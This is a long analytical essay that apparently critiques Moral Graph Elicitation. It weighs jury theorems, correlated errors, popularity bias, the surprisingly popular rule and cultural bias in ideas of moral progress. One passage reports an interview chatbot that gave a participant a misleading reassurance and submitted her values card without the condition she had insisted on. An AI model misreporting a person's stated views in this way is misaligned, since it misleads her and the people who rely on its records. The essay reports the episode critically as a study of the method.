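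Researchers can measure this effect in panels of language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about two independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. *SLMJury* could count those mistakes because its questions had known answers. Transition stories come with no known right answers, so nobody knows how strongly their readers' errors are linked.

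The same figures could come from readers with no judgment. Suppose a reader calls any well-told change wiser 70% of the time, whether or not it is a gain. Her competence is 0.7 for real gains and 0.3 for everything else. If 80% of the changes that GPT-4 proposes are real gains, her average is again 0.62, and a large crowd of readers like her is again right 80% of the time. But the crowd is right only because GPT-4 was, and the readers have added nothing. Similarly, a juror who always convicts will look competent in a town where the police mostly arrest guilty people. To test her judgment, we would have to see how she votes when the defendant is innocent.

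The organisers could make readers' judgments more independent by writing many stories for each pair of values. If each of fifteen readers got a different story, and each story independently had an 80% chance of being sound, the majority would be right 83% of the time instead of 77%. With 101 readers, it would be right 99% of the time instead of 80%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because stories by the same model probably share some faults, though having several people and several models write them would reduce this problem. None of this would help if the pair of values itself were misleading, as in the port, where readers would have liked nearly any story about a kindly master.

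### Errors that everyone might share

Some influences may affect every human judge. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that our ancestors' values survived because they helped people have descendants who lived, and that this would have happened whether or not the values were correct. These arguments conclude that the values are unjustified.

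They illustrate the reasoning with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Now suppose that a million people took the same pill. Their agreement about baobabs is no better evidence than one person's belief, because the pill is a common cause of all their beliefs.

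Some philosophers aim the argument at morality as a whole. Richard Joyce thinks our moral sense evolved to make people cooperate, so we can explain it without supposing that any moral judgments are true. Others aim it at particular values, such as the wish to see wrongdoers suffer or the preference for our own species. These narrower versions would matter most for a moral graph. If evolution gave people a taste for revenge, readers in every country might enjoy a story about a woman who used to forgive people easily and now takes revenge on anyone who wrongs her. Recruiting a more diverse group of participants would not remove that error.

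Debunking arguments show at most that we lack a reason to think our moral competence is above one half, and that we would be right or wrong together. They don't show that our competence is below one half, because our values might be right by luck even if selection had nothing to do with moral truth.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial. Some critics think the arguments would also discredit too many of our other beliefs. Constructivists reply more directly that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. If evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from.

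The most ambitious version, on which our values are hopelessly wrong and we can't correct them, gives no reason to abandon the moral graph, since every other method also starts from human values. The narrower versions allow for correction. For example, someone might learn where her wish for revenge came from and decide to give it less weight. Pete made a similar change when he gave up a principle after seeing that he had been relying on it, and a transition story could describe hers.

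### More than two answers

Condorcet's theorem covers choices between two answers, but the 2023 participants had three or four. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to votes with several options, where the most popular answer wins. In their version, each judge only has to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, and so can be right less than half the time.

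This helps when readers judge transition stories, because the question is difficult and has several plausible answers. Suppose a change really is a gain in wisdom, and each reader has a 45% chance of answering "wiser", 30% of answering "parallel" and 25% of answering "not sure". In a large group, "wiser" will almost certainly get the most votes. But the trial required more than half the votes. Fifteen such readers would produce a majority for "wiser" only 35% of the time, and 101 readers only 16%, so polling more people would make the method miss more real gains.

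Estlund's "disjunction problem" is the same point applied to specific claims. You can easily be right that the temperature won't rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, because almost any rise would make you right. Recognising when it will rise by exactly that much is much harder. If the organisers group "less wise", "parallel" and "not sure" as the single alternative to "wiser", careful readers may be right most of the time and still miss most real upgrades.

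A strict rule may still be the better choice, because the model has to use its discretion if the graph lacks an arrow, while a wrong arrow would lead it to give the same bad advice to everyone in that context.

### What eleven votes are worth

Suppose a change is equally likely to be a gain or not before anyone votes, and readers can only answer "wiser" or "not wiser". Then we can use fifteen people's votes to work out the chance that it is a gain.

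| Votes for "wiser" | Independent errors, competence 0.62 | Everyone reads the same story |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 62% | 62% |
| 9 of 15 | 81% | 76% |
| 11 of 15 | 97% | 80% |
| 15 of 15 | 99.9% | 80% |

An eight-to-seven vote gives exactly as much evidence as one person's opinion, because seven votes on each side cancel out. When the voters share a story, nine votes are already most of the way to the 80% limit, and a unanimous vote is hardly stronger evidence than an eleven-to-four vote.

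Eleven votes out of fifteen are still reasonable evidence about readers, though the share of similar people who would answer "wiser" could be anywhere from about half to about nine in ten. How good the votes are as evidence that the narrator became wiser depends on how often such stories mislead readers, and we can't learn that from the votes on a single story.

Near-unanimity can even be a reason for suspicion. In 1964, the United States Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised the use of force in Vietnam, by 88 votes to 2, about 98% in favour. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators were 98% reliable on such a question, or that they were only 2% reliable. The most likely explanation is that the senators all relied on the same false account from President Johnson.

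The agreement in the 2023 trial may have a similar cause. Participants seldom disputed the direction of a change, but they read only stories that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a gain.

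## Does "wiser" mean more than "popular"?

The participants who called the astronomer wiser may have seen that she had learned something, or they may just have liked curiosity better than discipline, as many Americans probably do. A vote of eleven to four fits either explanation. To choose between them, we need to know something about the voters.

### Holding, liking and judging

Suppose 100 parents discuss the boy who won't do his homework. In interviews, 60 say discipline guides them and 25 say curiosity does. After reading both cards, 50 say they would prefer a model that used the curiosity card to advise parents. After reading the astronomer's story, 70 say she became wiser. The parents have said which value they hold, which one they prefer, and whether they think moving to it is a gain.

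These numbers can differ because a person can answer the questions differently without contradicting herself. An exhausted father may rely on discipline every weekday evening and wish he didn't. The mother who enjoys a quiet house may prefer discipline and still think the astronomer learned something. The moral graph is only worth building if such people exist. If exactly the people who liked curiosity called the move to it wiser, an ordinary ballot would give the same result for less money.

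A vote total can't show whether they exist. Suppose 20 people judge the move from discipline to curiosity on a Monday, and another 20 judge it on a Friday. In both groups, 12 people prefer curiosity and 8 prefer discipline.

| Who answered "became wiser" | Monday group | Friday group |
|---|---|---|
| People who like curiosity better | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| People who like discipline better | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
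| Total | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Both groups would produce an edge. But in the Monday group, nearly everyone approved of the move only if it led to the value they already liked. If 12 of them had liked discipline and 8 curiosity, the total would have been about 48%, and there would have been no edge. The same change in the Friday group would have lowered the total only to 64%.

Real surveys contain splits like Monday's. Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* describes a study in which Americans rated how immoral various acts were, from 0 to 5. One act was eating one's own dog after a car had killed it. The 118 ratings averaged 3.3, but that average describes neither of two groups in the sample. The 45 people whose ratings seemed to depend on impurity and social taboos averaged 4.2, while the 15 who didn't seem to care about either averaged 1.5.

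*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses a similar problem in training models on people's preferences. One reply may be worth 2 to every user, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but anyone who cares about equality would choose the first. One way to capture this is to multiply the scores instead of adding them, so that for a pair of users the first reply gets 4 (2 × 2) and the second gets 3 (3 × 1). The paper cites two studies in which a single comparison from each person could not reveal which reply is better in this sense, though slightly richer questions can. For transition stories, the richer question could be which of the two values the participant would prefer the model to use.

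Even with that question, Monday's result wouldn't prove that people voted for their favourites. Some of the 12 may like curiosity because they relied on discipline for years and then learned better, in which case their liking came from their judgment. If someone who still likes discipline answers "wiser", that is good evidence, because her liking can't explain her answer. Her "no" would be ambiguous, since she may be defending her favourite or may have seen a real fault in the story.

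Friday's result has a different weakness, because people who call any well-told change wiser about 65% of the time would also produce roughly 8 of 12 and 5 of 8. They would be neither voting for their favourites nor judging the values, and only a reversed story could detect this.

The 2023 trial collected rough data on all three questions. Interviews recorded which value each participant held. Participants also looked at six cards and chose the ones they thought wise to apply in their scenario, which is close to saying which they liked. Then they judged the stories. Neither account of the trial breaks down the story votes by which value, old or new, participants held or chose. That comparison would show whether the average edge looks more like Monday or Friday.

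### Seeing a better person in a stranger who comes round to your view

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) argued that people believe everyone has a fundamentally good "true self", and so are more likely to see it in changes they approve of. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three 2014 experiments with 803 Americans.

In one experiment, participants read about strangers who had changed for better or worse in areas such as drinking, parenting and the treatment of ethnic minorities. They rated, on a nine-point scale, how true each stranger was now being to the deepest part of themselves. The average rating was 6.81 for good changes and 5.23 for bad ones.

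The other experiment is more relevant here, because liberals and conservatives disagree about which of its changes were good. Four strangers moved in a liberal direction, for instance from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and four in a conservative direction, for instance from atheism to religion. Participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within each stranger had always been calling that person to the change.

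| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each rated changes towards their own side at least a point higher, while independents rated both kinds nearly the same. The size of this bias is uncertain. By one standard measure, the interaction between participants' politics and the direction of the change explained about 4% of the relevant variation in the 2014 study, which had 201 participants, and 35% in the replication.

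Participants in these experiments did not say whether anyone had become wiser. But the question about what had always been calling the stranger is close to one half of the definition of "wiser", that the new value clarifies what had really mattered about the old one. A reader who believes a stranger was always a liberal at heart will probably also believe that a liberal value clarified what the stranger cared about.

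The bias did not fully determine the ratings. Conservatives rated changes in a liberal direction 5.57 on average, above the midpoint of 5. The changes included a greedy person becoming generous, which most conservatives presumably approve of. The descriptions were also very short and, unlike a transition story, gave no reasons for the change. Reasons might help readers set their politics aside, or they might convince only readers who already leaned that way.

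Participants also rated how well each change fitted social norms. Those who gave a change a higher rating were slightly more likely to see the true self in it, with correlations of 0.21 for the liberal changes and 0.16 for the conservative ones. So a change may seem truer to the person partly because people generally approve of it, though these correlations don't establish which belief causes the other.

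The trial could increase the effect of such a bias because its system sent participants stories close to their own values, so stories about religious values probably went mostly to religious people. If Republicans called a move towards a religious value wiser 80% of the time and Democrats 50% of the time, the average would be 74% in a group of 12 Republicans and 3 Democrats, and 56% in a group of 3 Republicans and 12 Democrats.

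### "Informed Autonomy"

Klingefjord and colleagues do have evidence that the graph can favour a value that an ordinary count would not, since "Informed Autonomy" rose by PageRank but not by direct votes. They used a prompt to find conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and chose the most common value in them. The 60 conversations contained 20 different values, and "Informed Autonomy" came up in only 22% of the conversations, or about 13. They treat it as an expert value because the people who gave it had relevant experience.

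If people who have faced this decision know something about how to advise others who face it, the method should produce this result, and it did so without anyone choosing experts in advance. However, Klingefjord and colleagues identified the expert value, "Informed Autonomy", by picking the most popular one in a small group, and about 47 of the 60 conversations led to other values. To show that the graph favors experience, they would need to report what happened to the other 19 values. If most of those fell, the graph may have favored "Informed Autonomy" for reasons that had little to do with who held it.

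If the direct votes are votes on stories, their contrast with PageRank also doesn't show that judgments about who became wiser differ from preferences. Both rankings use the same judgments, and their orders differ because PageRank follows chains of arrows instead of counting them. If every participant had voted for the value they liked, PageRank would still have produced a different order from the vote count, with some value at the top.

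The people who held "Informed Autonomy" could also vote for it, and the system was likely to show them stories about it. If 13 people each judged three such stories, they cast 39 votes, enough to supply the eight needed for a majority on up to four edges with an average number of votes. The institute could test whether these votes put the value first by removing them and running PageRank again. If "Informed Autonomy" still came first, people who had never faced the decision would have recognised a value that mattered to people who had. That would be much better evidence that voters who called a value wiser weren't simply choosing their own.

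### Republicans and Democrats who agree

According to the institute's first report, *OpenAI x DFT*, Republicans and Democrats in many instances voted for different values and then agreed that a third value was wiser than either. If so, some participants voted that another value was wiser than one they had supported, and their preference for that earlier value can't explain the vote.

But the report doesn't give the share of possible cases that these instances make up, and the search that found them had a low bar. It needed only one Republican who had voted for value A and one Democrat who had voted for value B, each of whom had judged value C wiser than their own choice. Suppose five Republicans who favour A read a story about moving from A to C, five Democrats who favour B read one about moving from B to C, and each has a 20% chance of answering "wiser". At least one person on each side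 will do so 45% of the time, so the search would count nearly half of such cases as agreement, even though on average four in five people on each side wouldn't judge C wiser.

A fairer test would compare how often members of each party answer "wiser" when the move is towards a value more common in the other party. If each party supplied 500 of the trial's roughly 1,500 judgments, the organisers could estimate the overall difference between the parties to within about six percentage points and compare it with the differences Lee and Feldman found. If Republicans and Democrats differed much less about transition stories than about one-line descriptions, the values cards and the question about wisdom would probably have helped people look past their politics.

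Cross-party agreement can rule out only preferences that differ between the parties. Participants agreed, for instance, that ChatGPT should help people think critically about different viewpoints instead of giving them a bulleted list. That may be the wiser way to advise someone, or Republicans and Democrats may both dislike bulleted lists. Party is probably the wrong division for the homework question, which calls for comparing people who favour discipline with people who favour curiosity.

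### Fair, or better than one's own?

The 89% figure might also show that people can judge another value to be wiser than their own, but this depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of it is right. It is either the share of participants who saw their value between its two neighbours and called its position fair, or the share who endorsed the winning value over their own. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the forum post that announced the paper, also makes the stronger claim, that participants "retroactively endorsed" values which others had judged wiser than theirs.

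The paper makes the stronger claim in an appendix, which refers back to the fairness section. Both descriptions therefore probably concern the same answers, and the weaker reading is safer.

If 89% of the people whose values lost really had preferred the winning value to their own, that would be impressive evidence, because they would have been judging against themselves. But even then, some might have deferred to the majority, since they answered after learning how others had voted. Their answers would then partly measure popularity.

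We also don't know how many people would call their position fair wherever their value was placed. The organisers could test this by showing a small group the same cards with the two neighbours swapped, so that the value voters had judged less wise appeared as the wiser one, and telling them about the swap afterwards. If 80% called that position fair too, only nine points of the 89% would be due to the arrows being right. The rest would be due to politeness or the satisfaction of seeing one's own value on a map.

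The test would be cleanest if participants took it before seeing any results. People who hold the old value would read a story whose narrator moves from that value to the new one, then say whether the narrator became wiser and which value they would rather the model used. Some might say that the narrator became wiser and that they now prefer the new value too, which would suggest that the story had taught them something. Others might say that the narrator became wiser but still prefer the old value themselves, as the mother who likes a quiet house would. If hardly anyone in a large sample gave this second answer, participants would probably be using "wiser" to mean "what I prefer".

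The 2023 data could provide a rough version of this test. Too few voters on any single edge held the value the narrator gave up, but the organisers could pool these voters across the graph. If they cast a third of the 1,500 judgments, the pooled data would estimate, to within about four percentage points, how often such people approve of leaving their value. A new trial could recruit 20 such voters for each pair of values and require approval from a majority of them as well as a majority overall. The Monday group's edge would then fail, with one vote in eight from these voters, and the Friday group's would pass.

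### "Existing opinion", and the reply

Some readers think the graph only records what people already believe. In a forum discussion titled *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, one contributor writes that moral graphs seem to elicit the "existing distributional landscape of values", and asks what happens if people have the wrong values and can't recognise it.

The first complaint is partly wrong about the graph. A survey of existing values would rank them by how many people hold them. In a moral graph, a value that one person in 500 holds can win if enough of the others think that moving to it is a gain. But their opinions about what counts as a gain are also existing opinions, so a critic can say that the graph maps those opinions instead of values, and that people form them mostly by asking which value they like.

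Klingefjord and colleagues would probably answer, as they did in *OpenAI x DFT*, that the edges do not represent "arbitrary opinions" because they follow a theory of how people reason and learn about morality. They could add that the interviews remove many popular slogans before anyone votes. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, and found that people who began with slogans felt as well represented by their final cards as everyone else did.

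This reply explains what the organisers wanted to measure, but not whether they succeeded. Organisers of a wine competition may have an excellent theory of taste and tell the judges to ignore the labels, but the usual way to find out whether the judges do so is to cover the labels. The result about slogans shows that people accept their own cards, but someone could have a thoughtful card of her own and still vote for whichever of two other cards she likes better.

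A reader of the forum post announcing the paper asked whether the researchers had collected data on how their results change under sensible variations of the process. They could vary whether participants choose a favourite before or after judging the story, or replace "became wiser" with "made a choice I like". If the new wording produced the same votes, asking which choice is wiser would add nothing to asking which one participants like.

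The complaint about wrong values is harder to test. Another contributor to the forum discussion replies by asking how we could know that our own values aren't also wrong, since we are people too. A third says that if people perceive values poorly, combining their judgments won't help. That seems right if everyone makes the same mistake, but if a minority sees something most people miss, we might find it with a better way of combining the votes.

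### Asking people to predict the vote

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a way to find such a minority without knowing who belongs to it. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The organisers then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. They say no but expect to be outvoted, because they understand why others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a very high share of "yes" answers. The actual share is lower than the average prediction, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

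Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions with known answers, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Pricing art resembles judging wisdom in that people are reluctant to give the rarer answer. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it in the right price range, but a majority of professionals recognised it as expensive only 10% of the time. The rule classified a work as expensive when only about a quarter of them said it was.

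To use the rule on transition stories, the organisers would also ask readers what percentage of other participants will say the narrator became wiser. Suppose 55% of readers say the astronomer became wiser, and the average prediction is 70%. A majority rule would add an edge from discipline to curiosity. But "not wiser" got 45% when readers expected 30%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and there should be no edge.

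An invented example shows why one might overrule a majority that was smaller than people expected. Suppose readers know that stories like this one get 85% approval if the change is a real gain and 55% if it only sounds like one. Before reading, they think there is a 56% chance that the gain is real. By Bayes' rule, a reader who finds the narrator wiser should raise this to 66%, and will predict that about 75% of people will agree. A reader who doesn't should lower it to 30%, and will predict that about 64% will find her wiser.

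If the change only sounds like a gain, 55% of readers will say "wiser" and the average prediction will be 0.55 × 75 + 0.45 × 64, or about 70%, so the vote falls short of the prediction. If the change is a real gain, 85% will say "wiser" and the average prediction will be only 73%, so the vote exceeds it. Readers know that curiosity is an attractive value, which raises their predictions as well as their votes. Comparing the two removes much of the effect of that appeal, which a majority vote can't do.

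The rule can also add edges, for example when readers see a story about moving from curiosity to discipline, expect it to be unpopular, and approve of it more often than they expected.

| Move | Said "wiser" | Predicted | Majority rule | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity | 55% | 70% | Edge | No edge |
| Curiosity to discipline | 45% | 30% | No edge | Edge |

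In an interview reported by PsyPost, Seung calls the method democratic because nobody has to say in advance who has special knowledge, and elitist because it tries to identify those who do. Klingefjord and colleagues make nearly the same claim about the moral graph. The two methods could work together, with predictions helping decide which edges to draw and PageRank still ranking the values.

An important weakness of the rule here is that it corrects only for the popularity people expect. Suppose parents think other parents are stricter than they really are, and so predict that 50% will approve of the move to curiosity when 65% do. "Wiser" would then be surprisingly popular because parents had misjudged one another's tastes, even if nobody knew anything about how children learn. Questions about state capitals are less vulnerable because people who know the right answer usually know why others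 get it wrong, whereas people who disagree about how to raise children often don't understand the other side that well.

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the best answer for ideal respondents, given the evidence they have. They also say it can fail if that evidence is incomplete or misleading, and a transition story written by GPT-4 may well be both. They suggest using the rule for questions in law and history whose answers nobody can check, but their experiments could not show whether it works on those.

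Fifteen voters would also be too few, because a true share of 55% can easily appear as 40% or 70%, so the gap between 55% and 70% could be chance. The organisers would need about 45 voters for the gap to be twice the standard error. They could sensibly try the rule first on a few important pairs, such as those involving "Informed Autonomy".

On a subject like abortion, some participants would try to manipulate the result. Someone who wants a religious value to win could predict that almost nobody will approve of it, which would make any approval look surprising. Prelec and colleagues recommend scoring predictions for accuracy, and answers by how far their popularity exceeds the predictions, so that people do best by answering honestly. This incentive would work better with participants who care about a small payment than with those who think a child's life is at stake.

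## Do the judgments follow one culture's idea of progress?

Asking people to predict the vote can bring out a minority who know better, but only if the organisers recruited that minority. All 500 participants in the 2023 trial were Americans. Klingefjord and colleagues give cost as the reason, and say it is not yet known how well the method works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. If most Americans share an idea of what growing wiser looks like, the arrows may only reflect that idea.

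### Which way the published arrows point

The published accounts describe a handful of the 100 edges in words. *OpenAI x DFT* reports that, for a person confused about a choice, participants thought it wiser to help her engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. Other edges concern how ChatGPT should present different viewpoints. Participants preferred helping people find a human mentor or explore the options to giving them a bulleted list, and thought helping them criticise the viewpoints for themselves was better still.

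| Less wise | Wiser | Towards deciding for oneself? |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | Igniting curiosity | Yes |
| Following one's intuition | Engaging with one's confusion | Towards reflection, but not self-expression |
| A list of viewpoints | Finding a mentor, or exploring the options | Unclear |
| Finding a mentor, or exploring the options | Thinking critically about the viewpoints | Yes |
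| Religious adherence | Faith-anchored personal growth | Yes |

The last row is less certain than the others because "Faith-anchored personal growth" won the branch containing "Religious Adherence" but may not have had a direct arrow from it. Still, three of the five rows lead from an outside guide, such as a routine, a mentor or a religious rule, to the person's own interests, criticism or conscience. The rise of "Informed Autonomy" in the abortion scenario fits this pattern.

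If participants had simply rewarded self-expression, they would have put curiosity above a healthy family environment, but they didn't. The institute chose these examples to explain the method to English-speaking readers, so they may not be typical.

Anyone could test for a lean towards individualism by classifying all 100 edges in the institute's data export. Two people could mark which value in each pair leaves more to the individual, without knowing which one participants had called wiser. If 60 pairs differed in this respect and there were no lean, about 30 edges would point towards the more individualist value, and chance would rarely produce more than 38. A count of 45 would be a clear lean. But GPT-4 proposed the direction of each move, so the lean could exist before anyone voted. The checkers would also have to count the proposals that failed and see whether participants rejected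 moves towards individualism less often than moves away from it.

Even if the judgments clearly lean one way, they might not be biased, because people who learn to decide more for themselves may usually become wiser. Looking at what happened to someone who disagreed can help us judge whether they do.

### A condition that disappeared

A language model rated the first messages about abortion for ideology, and the one from the woman who had come to oppose abortion scored highest. After several questions about her own life, she said that reading the Bible made her more confident in her decisions. The chatbot then offered her the card "Religious Adherence". Its list included feelings of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles, and the consequences of not following them.

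She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. She refused again, saying she could not encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted the card.

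The chatbot's reassurance was misleading, because a moral graph is meant to shape a model that talks to everybody. The card tells ChatGPT to help "the user" adhere to "their" religious beliefs, whatever those are. She had already rejected this twice. A survey organiser who dropped the condition from someone's answer would be misreporting it.

The method allows conditions like hers, since every arrow holds only for a stated context, and "when advising a Christian" could be one. But a language model writes the contexts from the scenarios, and participants see them only when they vote, so she had no way to add one.

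A context would have solved only half the problem, because she believes other religions are false for everybody, and no model that serves both Muslims and Christians can act on that. There is a good argument for overruling her, since people of different faiths have to share the model and none of them should be able to use it against the rest. But the organisers brought that principle of toleration with them. Participants didn't arrive at it by judging who became wiser, yet the finished graph makes it look as though everyone in the religious branch started from it.

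The interview does something similar to milder views. Klingefjord and colleagues give "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule that someone might propose, and *OpenAI x DFT* explains that the chatbot looks for the reason behind such a rule. It might find that the girl should have wise mentors. Many religious people would recognise this as part of what they meant. But a mentor gives advice that the girl can weigh, whereas a religious leader may have authority over her, and for some believers that authority is the reason for the rule.

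The test for ideology also affects some moralities more than others. The prompt that rated first messages counted a message as ideological if it contained political slogans, tried to persuade the reader, or made strong judgments about how other people live. People who think a family or congregation should hold its members to common standards will make such judgments. The score did not remove anyone from the trial, but it shows that the organisers thought slogans, persuasion and judgments of others had to be set aside to find a person's underlying value.

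"Faith-anchored personal growth" is a religious value. The idea that believers answer to God through their own conscience has a long history, above all in Protestant Christianity. A Catholic might add that the Church has to form a person's conscience before she can rely on it, and an observant Muslim or Jew might start from religious law. The sample matched the United States in age, sex and politics. About 1% of American adults are Muslims, so the sample probably included around five Muslims, and a typical group of fifteen voters would have only a 14% chance of including one.

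### Values in other countries

Researchers have surveyed people's values in many countries since 1981, mainly through the World Values Survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that much of the variation between countries falls along two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to parents, to secular ones. The other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression, including tolerance and personal choice. The United States scores high on self-expression but is more traditional than most rich countries.

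In Inglehart and Welzel's account, as people move towards self-expression, they tend to care less that children learn hard work and more that they learn imagination and tolerance. This is very close to the arrow from discipline to curiosity. They attribute the shift to growing up feeling secure, and it can reverse. After the Soviet economy collapsed, Russians put more weight on survival again. It would be odd to say that they had become less wise, since they were adjusting to a world where a steady income mattered more.

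In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed survey answers from 76 countries and found that values had moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, even as countries grew richer. The gap grew most over tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Australians, for example, became less likely to say that children should learn obedience, while Pakistanis became more likely to say it. So the American arrow on homework is about one of the things people around the world disagree on most.

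*OpenAI x DFT* responds to such evidence by noting that the survey asks whether people agree, for instance, that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but not why. The institute expects that people would agree with each other much more if they listed the ways of living that faith or science protects and the situations in which these matter.

This is plausible up to a point. A Pakistani father who insists on obedience and an Australian father who doesn't may both want a son who can look after himself. But agreeing on the underlying good doesn't settle which value is wiser, because someone has to say what that good is. GPT-4 said that discipline and curiosity were both about achievement and personal growth. If it had said that both were about becoming someone others can rely on, the story would have had to explain how following one's interests makes a person more reliable,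 and a story that moved from curiosity to discipline would have been easier to write.

Even if parents everywhere wanted achievement, the best way to encourage it might differ between cultures. In 1999, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to about a hundred children in San Francisco. White American children worked best at puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children worked best when they believed their mothers had chosen for them. The study was small and puzzles aren't homework, so it can't show how a model should advise parents in Asia. But it is a reason not to assume that the astronomer's hours of unforced research would motivate every ten-year-old.

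### The same charge against Kohlberg

Psychologists have already had this argument about Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which children and students in several experiments put roughly in his order. He developed them from interviews with boys in the Chicago area. In 1974, Elizabeth Simpson argued that the theory presented cultural bias as science. She thought its highest stages described the ideals of Western philosophers, and that people who reasoned well in other terms would receive low scores.

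Kohlberg and his colleagues responded by following young people in Turkey and on Israeli kibbutzim over several years and revising the scoring. They also insisted that the stages measure ways of reasoning about justice, and that nobody should use them to rank the moral worth of people or cultures.

In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found that people nearly everywhere went through the early and middle stages in the expected order, seldom skipping a stage or moving back. But stage 5, which is about rights and principles that laws ought to serve, did not appear in any of the village or tribal societies. Snarey found that the scoring manual didn't cover some of the villagers' arguments, especially about solidarity within a community, so raters would mark them too low, and he did not conclude that villagers reason less well.

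If moral graphs turned out the same way, the arrows between ordinary values would hold in many countries, but the values at the top would be local. That would be a problem because the top values are the ones that guide a model. It would also be easy to miss, because the organisers could truthfully report that people in different countries agreed on most arrows.

Snarey's complaint about the manual also applies to the values card. A card lists what a person attends to when choosing, and Klingefjord and colleagues want those choices to be ones she sees as part of her character or identity. Someone who does something because it is her turn, or because it is what a daughter-in-law does, may find little to put on such a list. The chatbot will keep asking what the duty means to her until she gives an answer, and the card will then describe that meaning instead of the duty.

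### Progress as an excuse

The philosopher Amy Allen thinks that the trouble goes deeper than a skewed sample. In *The End of Progress* (2016), she criticises theorists such as Jürgen Habermas, who defend modern European ideals of freedom and equality as the outcome of a long historical process of learning. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. These theorists justify their ideals by showing that people reached them through learning.
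2. But they can recognise the process as learning, and not only as change, because they already accept the ideals.
3. The same story implies that peoples who went another way have learned less.
4. European empires used that implication to excuse ruling over them.

Allen thinks people can keep their commitment to freedom and equality, and their hope that things will get better, but should hold these ideals more humbly. She wants people to see them as inherited from a particular history, without treating that history as proof that everyone else is behind.

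The weakest step is from saying that one group has learned something to saying that others lag behind. A person can defend a change as learning without ranking whole societies. If a family in Ohio gave up strict homework rules and their quarrels stopped because the boy now had someone to help him, they solved their own problem. That implies nothing about a family in Seoul that never had the problem. Kitcher and Taylor both understand progress in this way, and for Taylor an argument about a transition is meant for the person who goes through it. Allen also allows that people can improve in this local sense.

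Moral Graph Elicitation stays within these limits as long as an arrow records what a group of Americans would count as a gain for people like them in a given context. It goes beyond them once developers use the arrows for everybody. The institute wants one model that people around the world can consider wise. If a father in Jakarta asked such a model about his son, the answer would lead him towards curiosity, and he wouldn't know that it rested on the votes of perhaps fifteen Americans. He is free to ignore it, so this is nothing like colonial rule. But he can't argue with the people who judged his views on children less wise, as he might if a foreign neighbour told him so.

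Ideas of moral progress also exist outside the West. The American philosopher Stephen Angle defends what he calls Progressive Confucianism, which draws on the twentieth-century Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan. In Angle's account, people become better partly through ritual, meaning shared forms of courtesy and ceremony that train their feelings over many years. He also thinks Confucians should criticise their own tradition where it holds people back. For example, he rejects the traditional subordination of women because oppression keeps its victims from developing their virtue. He argues for equality from Confucian premises, and some more conservative Confucians reject his conclusion.

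Confucius tells a transition story in the *Analects*. At fifteen he set his heart on learning, and at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without doing wrong. He ends up where the astronomer does, doing what he wants without having to force himself. But he doesn't think the decades of practice were a mistake, because they made his desires worth following. Elsewhere in the book he ranks taking joy in something above knowing it, which is close to the card about curiosity.

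A participant who had grown up with these sayings might write a new card instead of just reversing the arrow. The card might be about practising something until one loves it, with a list that includes the point at which a rule begins to feel natural. It could receive arrows from both discipline and curiosity, since it includes both and gives some idea of when each should come first. It would be a more comprehensive value in Chang's sense. So a sample from one country can leave a better value out of the graph, as well as affect the direction of the arrows. Asking people abroad to vote on the existing 85 cards wouldn't add it.

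### The storyteller's culture

A more varied group of voters would still be reading stories written by a language model. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues gave several OpenAI models, including GPT-4, the ten survey questions that place countries on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. The models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told GPT-4 and its successors to answer like a person from a particular country. For 71% to 81% of countries, this moved the answers closer to those of the country's people.

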